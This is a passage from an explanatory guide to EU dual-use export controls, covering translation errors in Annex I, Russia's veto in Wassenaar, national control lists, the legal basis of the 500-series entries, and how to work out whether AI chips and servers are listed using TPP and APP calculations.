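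The adoption date matters because an act adopted before 9 September would have fallen within the first period and would not be evidence of renewal. AEB describes 14 September only as the day the Commission announced the update through a preliminary draft. But Bollhalder's date fits the timetable, since the two months for objections would have ended in mid-November, just before publication on the 19th.

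### When a translation is wrong

The Commission has to publish each edition in all 24 official languages, so a few mistakes are to be expected. The corrections that it adopted in June 2026 repaired four of them. They are set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026):

| Place in Annex I | What was wrong | Language versions | Act that introduced the error |
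|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "nuclear reactor" | The substance of the definition | Hungarian, Lithuanian, Slovak, Swedish | 2022/1 |
| 2B510.b.2 | Characteristics of a vacuum | Dutch, Greek, Slovenian, Swedish | 2025/2003 |
| 3B501.n.4 | Type of metal | Irish, Swedish | 2025/2003 |
| 3B501.n.7.b.1 | Type of filter | Swedish | 2025/2003 |

The Swedish version had all four errors. The oldest, about nuclear reactors, dated from the edition published in January 2022 and remained in five later ones, even though the Commission replaced the whole annex each time. Presumably the translators carried over passages that had not changed in English. Replacing the annex gives everyone a single text to consult, but translators don't necessarily retranslate the old passages.

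Errors like these can mislead exporters. A Swedish company selling chipmaking equipment might read the wrong metal in 3B501 and either wrongly conclude that its machine is unlisted or apply for a licence it doesn't need. All language versions of an EU act are equally authentic, and where they differ, the courts interpret them in light of one another and the rule's purpose. A court might still hesitate to punish a company for following the list in its own language.

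Correcting the list takes almost as long as changing it. The European Commission used the same power under Article 17 for the corrections, so Parliament and the Council again had two months to object. The act was then to take effect on the twentieth day after publication, whereas a new edition takes effect the day after. Unless both institutions cleared the act early, the corrections could not apply before the middle of September. The 2026 edition replaced the corrected annex on 20 November.

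## What the EU does when a regime cannot agree

Any one of Wassenaar's 42 members can block a new control, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, several EU governments have wanted to control quantum computers, AI chips and chipmaking machines that the regime had not listed. At first they put the items on their own national control lists. In 2025 all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted the same additional commitments, and the Commission wrote these into Annex I as the 500-series entries.

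### The veto in Wassenaar

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement make decisions at a plenary, normally held once a year, usually in December. Smaller bodies prepare recommendations beforehand. If one government does not agree, the others may have to wait a year to try again.

In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the regimes made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia following its war of aggression against Ukraine". The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block updates to the list of one regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

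In May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's top trade official, welcomed the promise, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The wording suggests that negotiators had already agreed on the text for some items and that only formal adoption was missing.

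Outsiders can't confirm which individual items Russia blocked, because Wassenaar's members keep their negotiations confidential. The best indication is what the EU later listed without a Wassenaar decision. This 500 series includes quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, high-temperature coatings and industrial 3D printing, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Hogan Lovells describes the items as blocked at the multilateral level but supported by EU member states.

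Despite the veto, Wassenaar members agreed some changes to the list every year from 2023 to 2025, and the Commission included each year's changes in the next edition of Annex I. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, agreed controls on peptide synthesisers.

Russia also has a motive to resist new Wassenaar entries, because each one could become another item it cannot buy. After the invasion, the United States, the EU and other supporters of Ukraine based their trade restrictions on Russia partly on the regimes' control lists, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in its review of 2022. SIPRI adds that the invasion started a debate about whether the regimes can last and whether Russia should stay in them.

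Admitting new members also requires consensus. Montenegro has met all the conditions for joining Wassenaar, but Russia has been obstructing the admission of new members "for some time", according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

### National lists

Article 9 of the Regulation lets a member state ban exports of items outside Annex I, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states. A national list applies only to exports from the state that adopted it (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*). If the Netherlands lists a chipmaking machine and Belgium does not, a Belgian company can normally export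 an identical machine from Belgium without a licence.

Article 10 partly closes this gap. It allows the Belgian authority to require a licence for an item on the Dutch list, even if Belgium has no list of its own. The Commission must have published the Dutch list, and the Belgian authority must have told the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns. A Belgian company that has received no such notice doesn't need a licence under Article 10, even if it knows that the machine is on the Dutch list.

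Article 10 was new in 2021, but national lists already existed under the 2009 regulation, which allowed member states to add their own controls. WTTL's *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists* describes EU controls before the present Regulation as exclusively multilateral, which is broadly true of Annex I but not of the national lists.

The table compares these two articles with the ways of getting an item into Annex I.

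| Measure | Who has to agree to the control | Which exporters need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wassenaar entry in Annex I | All 42 Wassenaar members | All in the EU |
| National list under Article 9 | One member state | Those exporting from that state |
| Article 10 | A second member state's authority | Those it has informed |
| 500-series entry in Annex I | In 2025, all 27 EU member states | All in the EU |

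The Commission published its first compilation of national lists in 2023. It included Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing, 3D printing and other emerging technologies, according to WTTL. More national lists followed. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) reported that by March 2024 governments were updating their lists without much coordination. Hogan Lovells counts seven member states with national controls on emerging technologies: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company with factories in three of these countries might have to classify the same product three times.

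The compilation of July 2026 has lists from only three states. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, summarises them:

- **Spain:** 3D printers for energetic materials (such as explosives and propellants), ammonium nitrate and related materials, equipment for making and inspecting chips, quantum computers, and surveillance and interception systems.
- **The Netherlands:** chipmaking equipment for lithography, deposition, etching and measurement, with related software and technology.
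- **Finland:** high-performance chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) and tensor processors (TPUs), with related computers and technology.

Some of the other four states may have dropped entries once Annex I covered the items. But Germany still has entries on its national export list, so exporters can't assume the compilation is complete. They can also consult the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), published in May, which collects measures that member states have taken under several articles of the Regulation, including Article 9. The gaps in the compilation also affect Article 10, which an authority can use only for items on a list that the Commission has published.

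Unless an entry says otherwise, the three lists apply to exports to every destination outside the EU's customs territory, including close allies. The EU's general export authorisations don't cover these exports, because they are for items in Annex I. A member state that wants to make such exports easier must issue its own standing permission, as Finland set out to do in 2024.

National lists change as Annex I grows. Spain's annual revision, published in May 2026, removed the separate annex on missile technology and brought the Spanish rules closer to the EU Regulation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Spain's Export Controls Regime* (2026). The July compilation still showed Spain's national control on 3D printers for energetic materials. The 2026 edition of Annex I, in force since November, includes equipment of that kind. Article 9 is only for items outside Annex I, so Spain will have to check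 whether its entry still covers anything the EU entry does not.

### Why Finland lists AI chips separately

Annex I has an entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16, and Finland has another, 3A901.c, mainly because Finland acted first. Its national list took effect on 15 September 2024, exactly 14 months before the 500 series in Annex I.

The Finnish entry sets two conditions, which appear in English in Aalto University's *National control list* (2024), an unofficial translation. The chip must be able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic with volatile memory. It must also have a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The list gives the example of a chip with two processor units, each capable of 200 trillion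 16-bit operations per second:

2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

This chip passes the performance test, but 3A901.c would not cover it if it could exchange data at only 500 gigabytes per second. The Finnish-language text, available from the legal publisher Edilex (2024), has the same threshold of 6,000. A related entry, 4A902, covers any computer that contains at least one of these chips, so a server with a single listed accelerator is also on the Finnish list.

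The 500 series made most of the Finnish list redundant, because Annex I now covered quantum computers, cryogenic chips and the equipment for cooling and testing them, along with some etching machines, electron microscopes and metal 3D printers. Both lists also contain chips used for AI computations, but the entries differ, according to *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025) from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Exporters must use the EU number if the EU entry covers the chip, and the Finnish number if only the Finnish entry does. The Finnish number would never be needed if every chip in the Finnish entry, 3A901.c, also fell under Annex I, so that entry apparently covered some chips that the EU entry did not.

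If a chip meets 3A901.c but no entry in Annex I, a company needs a licence to export it from Helsinki. A company in Tallinn can export the same chip without one, unless the Estonian authority invokes Article 10 or another control applies.

In June 2026 the Finnish government proposed deleting its national entries for items already on the EU list and adding two entries for certain drones, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Public consultation begins on amendments to legislation on export control of* (2026). Three industry associations, led by the defence and aerospace association PIA, supported the proposal's aims, especially more efficient and predictable regulation, in their joint comment *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi kaksikäyttötuotteiden vientivalvonnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026). With the overlapping entries set aside, the Finnish list in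 the July compilation covers chips, the computers that contain them, and related technology.

The 2026 edition of Annex I may have reduced the difference further. It added advanced computing chips that, according to The Brussels Times, "incorporate one or more digital processing units", wording that closely resembles the first paragraph of 3A901.c. A Finnish exporter who classified a chip under the national entry before 20 November 2026 therefore has to compare it with 3A501 again.

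Finland also had diplomatic reasons for making a list. *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland* (2024), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, says that the list would help Finland get advanced technology from countries with similar controls. On 6 September 2024 the United States imposed controls on items corresponding to those on the Finnish list and included a licence exception for countries with comparable controls. Finland qualified on 17 September, two days after its list took effect. These reasons explain the list as a whole better than they explain the chip entry, because the United States had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022.

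### From the White Paper to the 500 series

The Commission published its White Paper on Export Controls on 24 January 2024, setting out proposals that did not themselves change the law. One of the main proposals was a way for EU member states to adopt controls that Russia had vetoed in Wassenaar but the other members had agreed on, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. "Wassenaar minus one" means the other members going ahead without Russia.

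EU ministers discussed the White Paper in May 2024. They asked for "further analysis" of an act that would let the EU temporarily add new items to its list to reflect commitments member states had accepted in the regimes. They also wanted regular meetings on export control policy. Export Compliance Daily reported that several trade groups had been urging the Commission to find a way around the deadlock. Dombrovskis said the EU needed to move towards "one set of uniform EU controls".

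A year later, on 23 May 2025, the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, which provided the basis for common action. The Commission sent documents on the planned update to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group on 12 June. It adopted the new edition on 8 September, and the 500-series entries took effect on 15 November.

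The Commission used its existing power under Article 17 to add the new entries in the same annual update as the regimes' decisions, rather than proposing a separate act. The 2025 act sets no expiry date for them. Their separate numbers make them easy to find, which would help if Wassenaar later adopted the same controls and the Commission wanted to move them to the ordinary series.

The Commission did the same in 2026. According to The Brussels Times, the new edition combined decisions that the regimes took in 2025 with additional commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. AEB lists new items under 3A501, including more chips and certain power switches. It also lists equipment under 3B501 for depositing metals on chips, making and inspecting masks (the patterned plates used to print circuits), and cleaning wafers. The practice began as a response to a blocked negotiation,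 but it now looks like a regular part of the annual update.

### Whether Article 17 reaches that far

Article 17 ties the Commission to commitments that member states accepted "as members of" the export control regimes, or by ratifying treaties. The 500 series is lawful only if the additional commitments fit that description. The argument that they do can be set out in five steps:

1. The Commission may add an item to Annex I if this matches a commitment that member states have accepted as members of a regime.
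2. A state can accept such a commitment even if the regime as a whole has not adopted it.
3. The member states that belong to Wassenaar accepted the additional commitments as members of it.
4. It doesn't matter that Cyprus is outside Wassenaar.
5. The Commission may therefore add the items.

The main difficulty is whether a commitment can count without a decision by the regime. The wording of Article 17 gives the Commission some support, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted and does not mention lists that a regime has adopted. The regimes' decisions are themselves political promises with no legal force of their own. If 42 governments promise each other to control quantum computers, each of them has accepted a commitment. It is not obvious that this changes if Russia declines and the others make the same promise. Wassenaar also leaves implementation to "national discretion",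 so its members can control more than the common list.

But the freedom to control more is different from a commitment accepted *as a member*. Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, so the phrase most naturally refers to commitments they adopted together. A looser reading would hardly limit the Commission at all. The 27 governments could agree among themselves to control almost any industrial product, call the agreement a Wassenaar commitment, and have the Commission list the product. Parliament could then only object, whereas it negotiates the text of ordinary legislation.

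The argument is stronger if Wassenaar members outside the EU accepted the same commitments, because the commitments would then have some connection to the regime and not only to the EU's own wishes. Recital 3 of the 2025 act, which gives the reason for the new entries, doesn't establish whether those non-EU members did. It mentions no governments other than the member states and doesn't describe what those states accepted.

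The recital says that the member states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". Read literally, this cannot be true of Cyprus, which is not a member of the arrangement. But the word "also" suggests another reading, that all 27 accepted the commitments as EU member states and those in Wassenaar accepted them as members of the regime too. In its July 2026 report on its use of the power, the European Commission left out "also" and referred to commitments undertaken by member states "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

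The Commission has for years added entries to Annex I from Wassenaar, which Cyprus has not joined, and from the missile regime, which nine member states have not joined. Article 17 must therefore not require every member state to belong to the relevant regime, at least for ordinary entries, and there is no clear reason to demand more for the 500 series. This weakens the objection based on Cyprus, as does the fact that Cyprus accepted the additional commitments, whereas nobody asks for its consent to an ordinary Wassenaar entry.

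The case would be harder if one of the 26 EU countries in Wassenaar refused to agree to a control, because Article 17 refers to "Member States" without specifying how many. In 2025 all 26 agreed, so the Commission did not have to decide whether 20 would have been enough.

The Commission's memorandum says that the power under Article 17 covers certain commitments that member states made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added to the control list". Recital 3 reports the notice of 23 May and concludes that Annex I should be amended accordingly. Neither passage explains why a commitment counts before the regime adopts it. Recital 2 fits awkwardly with the Commission's position, because it says that decisions on listed items are taken within "internationally agreed dual-use controls".

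The ministers' request in May 2024 to study a new act suggests that not everyone was sure Article 17 already covered blocked items. It does not prove that the power was missing, because the ministers may only have wanted a clearer legal basis, or one that made the controls temporary.

Published commentary has focused more on the policy than on this legal point. Holland High Tech, a Dutch organisation that promotes the technology sector, called the update a break from the existing system based on Wassenaar agreements. It cited a Financial Times report that the Commission had acted without international consensus for the first time since the 2022 invasion. *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update* (2025), by the law firm CMS, describes the update as part of an effort to turn export controls into a broader "economic security toolkit". Neither source argues that the act is invalid.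 But CMS's description suggests a possible legal challenge, because Article 17 allows the Commission to carry out regime commitments and does not mention economic strategy.

Parliament and the Council did not block the 2025 or 2026 editions. This gives the 500 series political support, but it cannot create a power that the Regulation doesn't grant. Only the EU's courts can declare an EU act invalid. An exporter refused a licence for a 500-series item could challenge the refusal in a national court and ask it to refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice.

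On balance, the Commission's reading is defensible but not the most natural one. The best argument for it is that the regimes have only ever produced political promises. Its main weakness is that the Commission has not explained what would stop member states from using the same route for controls unrelated to Wassenaar.

### Are these "EU autonomous controls"?

People often call the 500 series "EU autonomous controls", and Pillsbury uses the similar phrase "EU-only controls". These labels are accurate in that the entries bind exporters without a decision by any international regime. The University of Liège more carefully describes the entries as a response to risks on which EU member states agreed but the regimes could not reach unanimity.

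The label "EU-only" is misleading because the controls are not limited to the EU. Pillsbury itself reports that the UK is adopting similar ones, and the United States has controlled items corresponding to those on Finland's list since September 2024. Many of those items are now in the 500 series. An exporter who took the label literally might wrongly assume that a British or American competitor could ship the same machine freely.

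The term "autonomous" also conflicts with recital 3, which bases the entries on commitments that governments accepted as members of Wassenaar. The Commission has to maintain that position, because Article 17 gives it no power to add items on the EU's own initiative. If the EU had added the controls that way, the act that created them would be invalid. "Autonomous" fits national lists under Article 9 better, since a single government can adopt those for its own reasons. "Additional commitments" is a more accurate term for the EU entries.

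### Uniform controls and the future of Wassenaar

The Commission's main argument for the 500 series is uniformity. Its memorandum refers to simultaneous, uniform and public controls in all 27 member states. Finland already had a national list, and its Ministry for Foreign Affairs agrees that common controls are more effective and transparent and let companies compete on equal terms. The argument is strong, for the same reasons that favour having a common EU list.

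The 500 series has reduced the differences between national controls but not removed them. The July 2026 compilation, published eight months after the new entries took effect, still contained Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment, Spanish controls on quantum computers and Finnish controls on AI chips. New differences can still appear because national governments can act faster than the EU, and some want to control more than all 27 member states will accept.

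The other advantage is speed. The 500-series entries took effect 176 days after the member states notified the Commission, compared with 10.5 to 22.5 months for the regime decisions in the same edition. But that count leaves out the slowest part, the almost 16 months between the White Paper and the notice. Finland's list, meanwhile, had been in force since September 2024. If the Commission continues to rely on acceptance by every member state, any of the 27 can still hold up a new entry, much as Russia can in Wassenaar. EU governments will probably agree more often, though, because they have more in common with each other than with Russia.

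One argument for waiting for consensus is that a regime decision covers more countries. A Wassenaar entry commits all 42 members, including Russia, Turkey and India, while a 500-series entry binds only exporters in the EU. If other countries don't adopt the same control, buyers can turn to suppliers there, and European companies lose business without much gain in security. Consensus also makes it harder to dismiss a control as a way for one bloc to hold back its competitors. In CMS's view, the EU now treats chips and quantum technology as strategic domains, so a country subject to the controls might doubt that their only purpose is to limit weapons.

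The 500 series' effect on Wassenaar itself is less clear. Governments that can act without the regime have less reason to spend years negotiating in it, and Russia has less to gain by offering compromises. But EU governments can now stay in Wassenaar without leaving important technology uncontrolled, which weakens the case for abandoning or replacing the regime. The record so far fits this more hopeful view slightly better, because Wassenaar's members still agreed on some changes in 2025, after the EU had shown it would act without them.

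Parliament and the Council could remove the legal doubt by amending Article 17 to specify whether commitments count when a regime is deadlocked, and how many member states must accept them. The Commission's evaluation of the Regulation is an opportunity to do so. The public consultation for that evaluation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026 (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*).

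## How to tell whether an AI chip or server is listed

The Finnish company that wants to sell a server with eight AI accelerators first has to check whether the accelerators are listed, because under the 2025 text of Annex I, one listed chip is enough to put the whole server on the list. Whether a chip is listed depends mainly on its Total Processing Performance (TPP). A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips is listed. A server with eight of the older A100s probably isn't, although a mistake in the EU's own worked example implies that it is.

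### The test in the 2025 text

Entry 3A501.a.16 in the European Commission's 2025 edition covers integrated circuits with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Running a neural network consists largely of repeating this step, so the measure suits AI chips.

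The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Datasheets give a chip's speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or, for floating-point numbers, in teraFLOPS. These figures already include the 2, so the exporter only has to multiply them by the bit length. Doubling them again would give the A100 a TPP of almost 10,000 and wrongly put it on the list.

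The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ in size, the larger one counts. The size of the running total doesn't matter, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits has a bit length of 8 for that operation.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the peak rate for each bit length that the chip supports. The right figure is the highest one that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, even if no customer ever reaches it.
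2. Use the rates for dense matrices, which are tables of numbers that the chip processes in full.
3. Multiply each rate by its bit length and keep the highest result.
4. If the chip has several processing units, add up their results. The headline figure for a graphics processor (GPU) normally covers the whole chip already.
5. Compare the total with 6,000.

A hurried exporter is most likely to make a mistake in the second step. Many recent chips can skip some of the zeros in a "sparse" matrix, which doubles their theoretical speed, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure. Nvidia markets its RTX 5080 gaming card with 1,801 "AI TOPS", a sparse figure for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length of 4 gives 7,204, which is over the threshold. The dense rate is half the sparse rate, so the card's TPP is only about 3,600, below the threshold.

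The entry has no exemption for chips whose performance the seller has limited with software, unlike the entry for frequency changers, which has one in the Note to 3A225. Since the 2025 text requires using the highest rate theoretically possible, an exporter shouldn't rely on a driver setting to bring a chip below 6,000. Permanently disabling part of the chip in the factory is different, because the chip can then no longer reach the higher rate.

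### What changed in November 2026

The 2026 edition added more chips to 3A501, and The Brussels Times also mentions electronic assemblies among the additions. According to Bollhalder, the Commission adopted the act as C(2026) 6323. The Brussels Times, Bollhalder and AEB do not give performance thresholds for the new items.

A chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more is very likely still listed, because the Commission announced additions to this part of the list and no removals. But a chip below 6,000 may now be listed under one of the new paragraphs. The results in the rest of this section are based on the 2025 text, so an exporter has to compare them with 3A501 and Category 4 in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 before shipping.

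The Commission's summary of changes to Annex I can't settle whether a product is listed. The summary for the previous edition, *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), carries a notice that it has no legal force.

### Eight chips compared

The table uses the manufacturers' peak rates for dense 8-bit arithmetic, rounded. At 8 bits, the threshold of 6,000 corresponds to 750 trillion operations per second.

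| Chip or card | Main use | Trillions of operations per second (8-bit, dense) | TPP | Listed under 3A501.a.16 (2025 text)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Data centres, made for China | 296 | 2,368 | No |
| Nvidia A100 | Data centres | 624 | 4,992 | No, by the formula |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming | 661 | 5,285 | No, by the formula |
| Nvidia L40S | Data centres | 733 | 5,864 | No, by the formula |
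| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming | 838 | 6,704 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | Data centres | 1,979 | 15,832 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | Data centres | 2,615 | 20,919 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | Data centres | 4,500 | 36,000 | Yes |

The entry depends only on a chip's performance, not on the market the manufacturer designed it for. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, is therefore listed, while the L40S, which Nvidia sells to data centres for AI work, falls just below the performance threshold.

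For these eight chips, no other bit length gives a higher result. The A100, for example, reaches 312 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 is also 4,992. The results often match because chips often work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, is more than twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so an exporter who used only its 8-bit rate would understate its TPP.

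A chip can also have more than one rate at the same bit length, in which case the exporter has to use the highest. The RTX 5090 performs 838 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second if it keeps the running total in 16 bits, but only about half as many if it keeps the total in 32 bits. The lower rate would give a TPP of about 3,350, which is too low for the card to be listed.

Products with the same name can have different TPPs. The laptop version of the RTX 5090 uses a smaller chip than the desktop card. Nvidia advertises it with 1,824 AI TOPS, and its TPP is about 3,650, well below the desktop card's. The H100 also comes in several versions, and the one that plugs into an ordinary server slot is slower than the SXM version in the table. Both of these H100s have TPPs far above the threshold of 6,000, but for a chip nearer the threshold, the exporter needs the datasheet for the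 exact model in the shipment.

AMD's MI300X raises a different problem because it combines several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Eight of them do the computing, each with a TPP of about 2,600, so none would be listed alone. AMD's older MI250X, the accelerator in Finland's LUMI supercomputer, has two computing dies with a TPP of about 3,060 each, and the package only just exceeds the threshold, at 6,128.

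A package containing several chips should count as one chip. The list's Note on integrated circuits in 3A001.a includes "multichip integrated circuits", meaning several chips joined on a common base. The Commission didn't repeat that Note under 3A501.a, but both paragraphs have the heading "General purpose integrated circuits", and it would be odd for the term to have a narrower meaning in the newer entry. A narrower meaning would also let a manufacturer avoid the control by splitting a large chip into smaller ones and packaging them together.

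### The mistake in the worked example

A Technical Note to 3A501.a.16 gives two ways for a chip to reach a TPP of 6,000. One is 750 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, and the other is 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. The first is correct:

750 × 8 = 6,000

The second is not:

300 × 16 = 4,800

A chip would need 375 teraFLOPS at 16 bits to reach 6,000. The error likely comes from adapting the US list, which has a nearly identical note for its own threshold of 4,800. The American examples are 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, both correct for 4,800. Whoever adapted the note to the higher threshold apparently changed the 8-bit figure but forgot to change the 16-bit one.

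The mistake matters for chips between 300 and 375 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, which include three in the table: the A100 (312), the RTX 4090 (about 330) and the L40S (about 362). All three are below the threshold under the formula but above it under the 16-bit example.

The threshold of 6,000 is in the entry itself, and the formula leaves no room for interpretation, so an example in the Technical Note can't change the result. An authority that wanted to control the A100 could point out that Technical Notes are part of the legal text, and that this one presents 300 teraFLOPS as enough. But the same sentence also gives the correct 8-bit figure of 750, and the A100's 8-bit rate of 624 is well short of that. Treating the chip as listed would mean relying on the incorrect example and ignoring the correct one. A court would probably be reluctant to punish an exporter who had done the arithmetic correctly.

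So the A100 is best treated as outside 3A501.a.16. The translation corrections of June 2026 didn't cover this example, the published accounts of the 2026 edition don't mention a correction, and no licensing authority appears to have commented publicly on the discrepancy. Anyone selling A100s, RTX 4090s or L40S cards should first check whether the example has changed in the 2026 text and, if it hasn't, consider asking the licensing authority. In Germany, a company that regularly exports one of these cards could request an *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, BAFA's opinion that a product is not on the list.

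### Cards, servers and a gaming PC

Customers usually buy AI chips already installed in a card or server. These products have their own entry, 4A507, which 3A501.a.16 cross-references. It covers digital computers and electronic assemblies that contain at least one chip listed in 3A501.a.16. An electronic assembly is a set of connected components that is replaceable as a unit, such as a graphics card.

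Entry 4A507 is simpler to apply than General Note 2, the rule on unlisted products with listed components, because the exporter doesn't have to judge whether the chip is the principal element. A €60,000 server with one H100 is listed even if memory and storage account for most of its price.

However, the exporter doesn't add up the performance of separate chips. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of almost 40,000, but 4A507 doesn't apply because each chip has a TPP of 4,992. A desktop computer with one RTX 5090 is listed because that chip's TPP is 6,704. For the Finnish company, the result therefore depends on the model of accelerator, not the number.

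General Note 2 is still needed for products that are neither computers nor electronic assemblies. Suppose a €1.5 million hospital scanner uses one H100 to process its images. The scanner is a medical device with a computer inside it, and the accelerator is a small part of its value, so General Note 2 would not normally apply. If the manufacturer later sends the hospital a spare accelerator card, the card itself is listed under 4A507.

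The gaming PC is a harder case because of Note 1 at the start of group 3A. Under this Note, a component specially designed for other equipment takes the status of that equipment. The exceptions include most of the chips in 3A001.a and the cryogenic chips in 3A501.a.15, but not the AI chips in 3A501.a.16, so Note 1 applies to AI chips.

A shop that wants to send a PC with an RTX 5090 to a customer in Brazil might therefore argue that the PC is outside 4A507 because it contains no listed chip. The shop would reason that the chip takes the status of the gaming card Nvidia designed it for, and that the card is an ordinary consumer product and is not listed.

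This argument is circular because, under 4A507, whether the card is listed depends on whether the chip is. If the shop assumes that the card is unlisted, it can conclude that the chip is unlisted and that its assumption was right. An official who assumes that the card is listed can confirm that assumption just as easily.

Two good reasons support the official's view. First, if the shop's argument worked for the RTX 5090, it would also work for the H100, which Nvidia designed for accelerator modules and servers, and entry 4A507 would cover almost nothing. Second, the RTX 5090's chip isn't clearly "specially designed" for any one product, because Nvidia uses the same design in professional workstation cards and many companies build PCs around it.

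So the shop should treat the PC as listed and get an authorisation, even though anyone can buy the same PC over the counter. The general notes to Annex I exempt some software that shops sell to the public without restriction, but they contain no such exemption for hardware.

Note 1 makes more sense for a chip developed for one particular machine other than a computer, such as the signal processor in an ultrasound scanner. If that chip reached 6,000, it could take the scanner's status and stay off the list. An exporter who ships the chip mounted on a circuit board would still have to consider 4A507, because the board is an electronic assembly.

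Another drafting gap affects companies that export uncut wafers, the round discs on which chips are made. Under Note 3 to group 3A, exporters must assess a wafer against several paragraphs of 3A001 if its function has already been determined, but the note doesn't mention 3A501. Read literally, this could mean that a wafer full of AI chips isn't listed until someone cuts it up. That can hardly be the intention, so a company exporting such wafers should ask the authority before relying on the literal reading.

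### Older entries that may still apply

Annex I controlled powerful computers long before it had a test for AI chips, and those older entries still apply. A server that is not controlled under the TPP test can still be listed under one of them.

The most important entry is 4A003, which covers computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientists need that precision to simulate weather, aircraft or nuclear explosions. It is unnecessary for neural networks, which engineers usually run with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

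To calculate APP, the exporter multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit rate by a weighting and adds up the results. The weighting is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other kind. A vector processor must have, among other things, at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. GPUs are organised differently, so the lower weighting probably applies to them.

An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. For the Finnish company's server with eight of them:

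8 × 67 × 0.3 = 161 Weighted TeraFLOPS

That is more than twice the limit, so the server would be listed under 4A003 even if 4A507 didn't exist. With A100s, which reach 19.5 trillion each, the result is 47, which is below the limit. The higher weighting would give 140, which is above the limit, so the company should record why it chose 0.3. A single H100 card is below 70 with either weighting.

APP has little to do with AI performance, as more recent chips show. Nvidia removed most of the B300's 64-bit capability to make room for faster low-precision arithmetic. A server with eight B300s performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second in total, which gives it an APP of at most 9. The server is much better at AI work than the H100 server, but its APP is far below the 4A003 threshold, so only the TPP test covers it.

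Two other entries sound as if they were written for AI. Entry 3A001.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits", with no performance threshold. Entry 4A004 covers neural computers, which the list defines as devices that mimic neurons in hardware by strengthening or weakening the connections between computing elements in response to earlier data.

An ordinary GPU doesn't fit that definition, because it stores a neural network as numbers in memory and multiplies them as it would any others. The clearest candidates are experimental "neuromorphic" chips, such as Intel's Loihi, whose circuits imitate neurons that fire and adapt.

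The scope of 3A001.a.9 is less certain, since the 2025 text doesn't explain the term "neural network integrated circuit". A narrow reading is more convincing than a literal one. Many phones and laptops now contain a small processor just for neural networks, so on a literal reading most of the world's new phones would contain a listed component. The cross-reference under 3A001.a.9 to 3A501.a.16, for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, also suggests that the drafters saw a need for a separate entry for powerful AI chips. A company whose chip can only run neural networks should still check with the authority, because a low TPP doesn't exclude it from 3A001.a.9. Under Note 2 to group 3A, if the manufacturer has permanently designed such a chip for a specific function in another product, such as a camera, the chip takes that product's status.

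Programmable logic chips have their own entries. The best-known kind is the field programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits customers can reconfigure after buying it. Some companies use FPGAs to run neural networks, and chip designers use large boards of FPGAs to test new designs before manufacture.

Entry 3A001.a.7 lists an FPGA that has either of these characteristics:

- more than 700 digital inputs and outputs
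- high-speed links that can together send at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction

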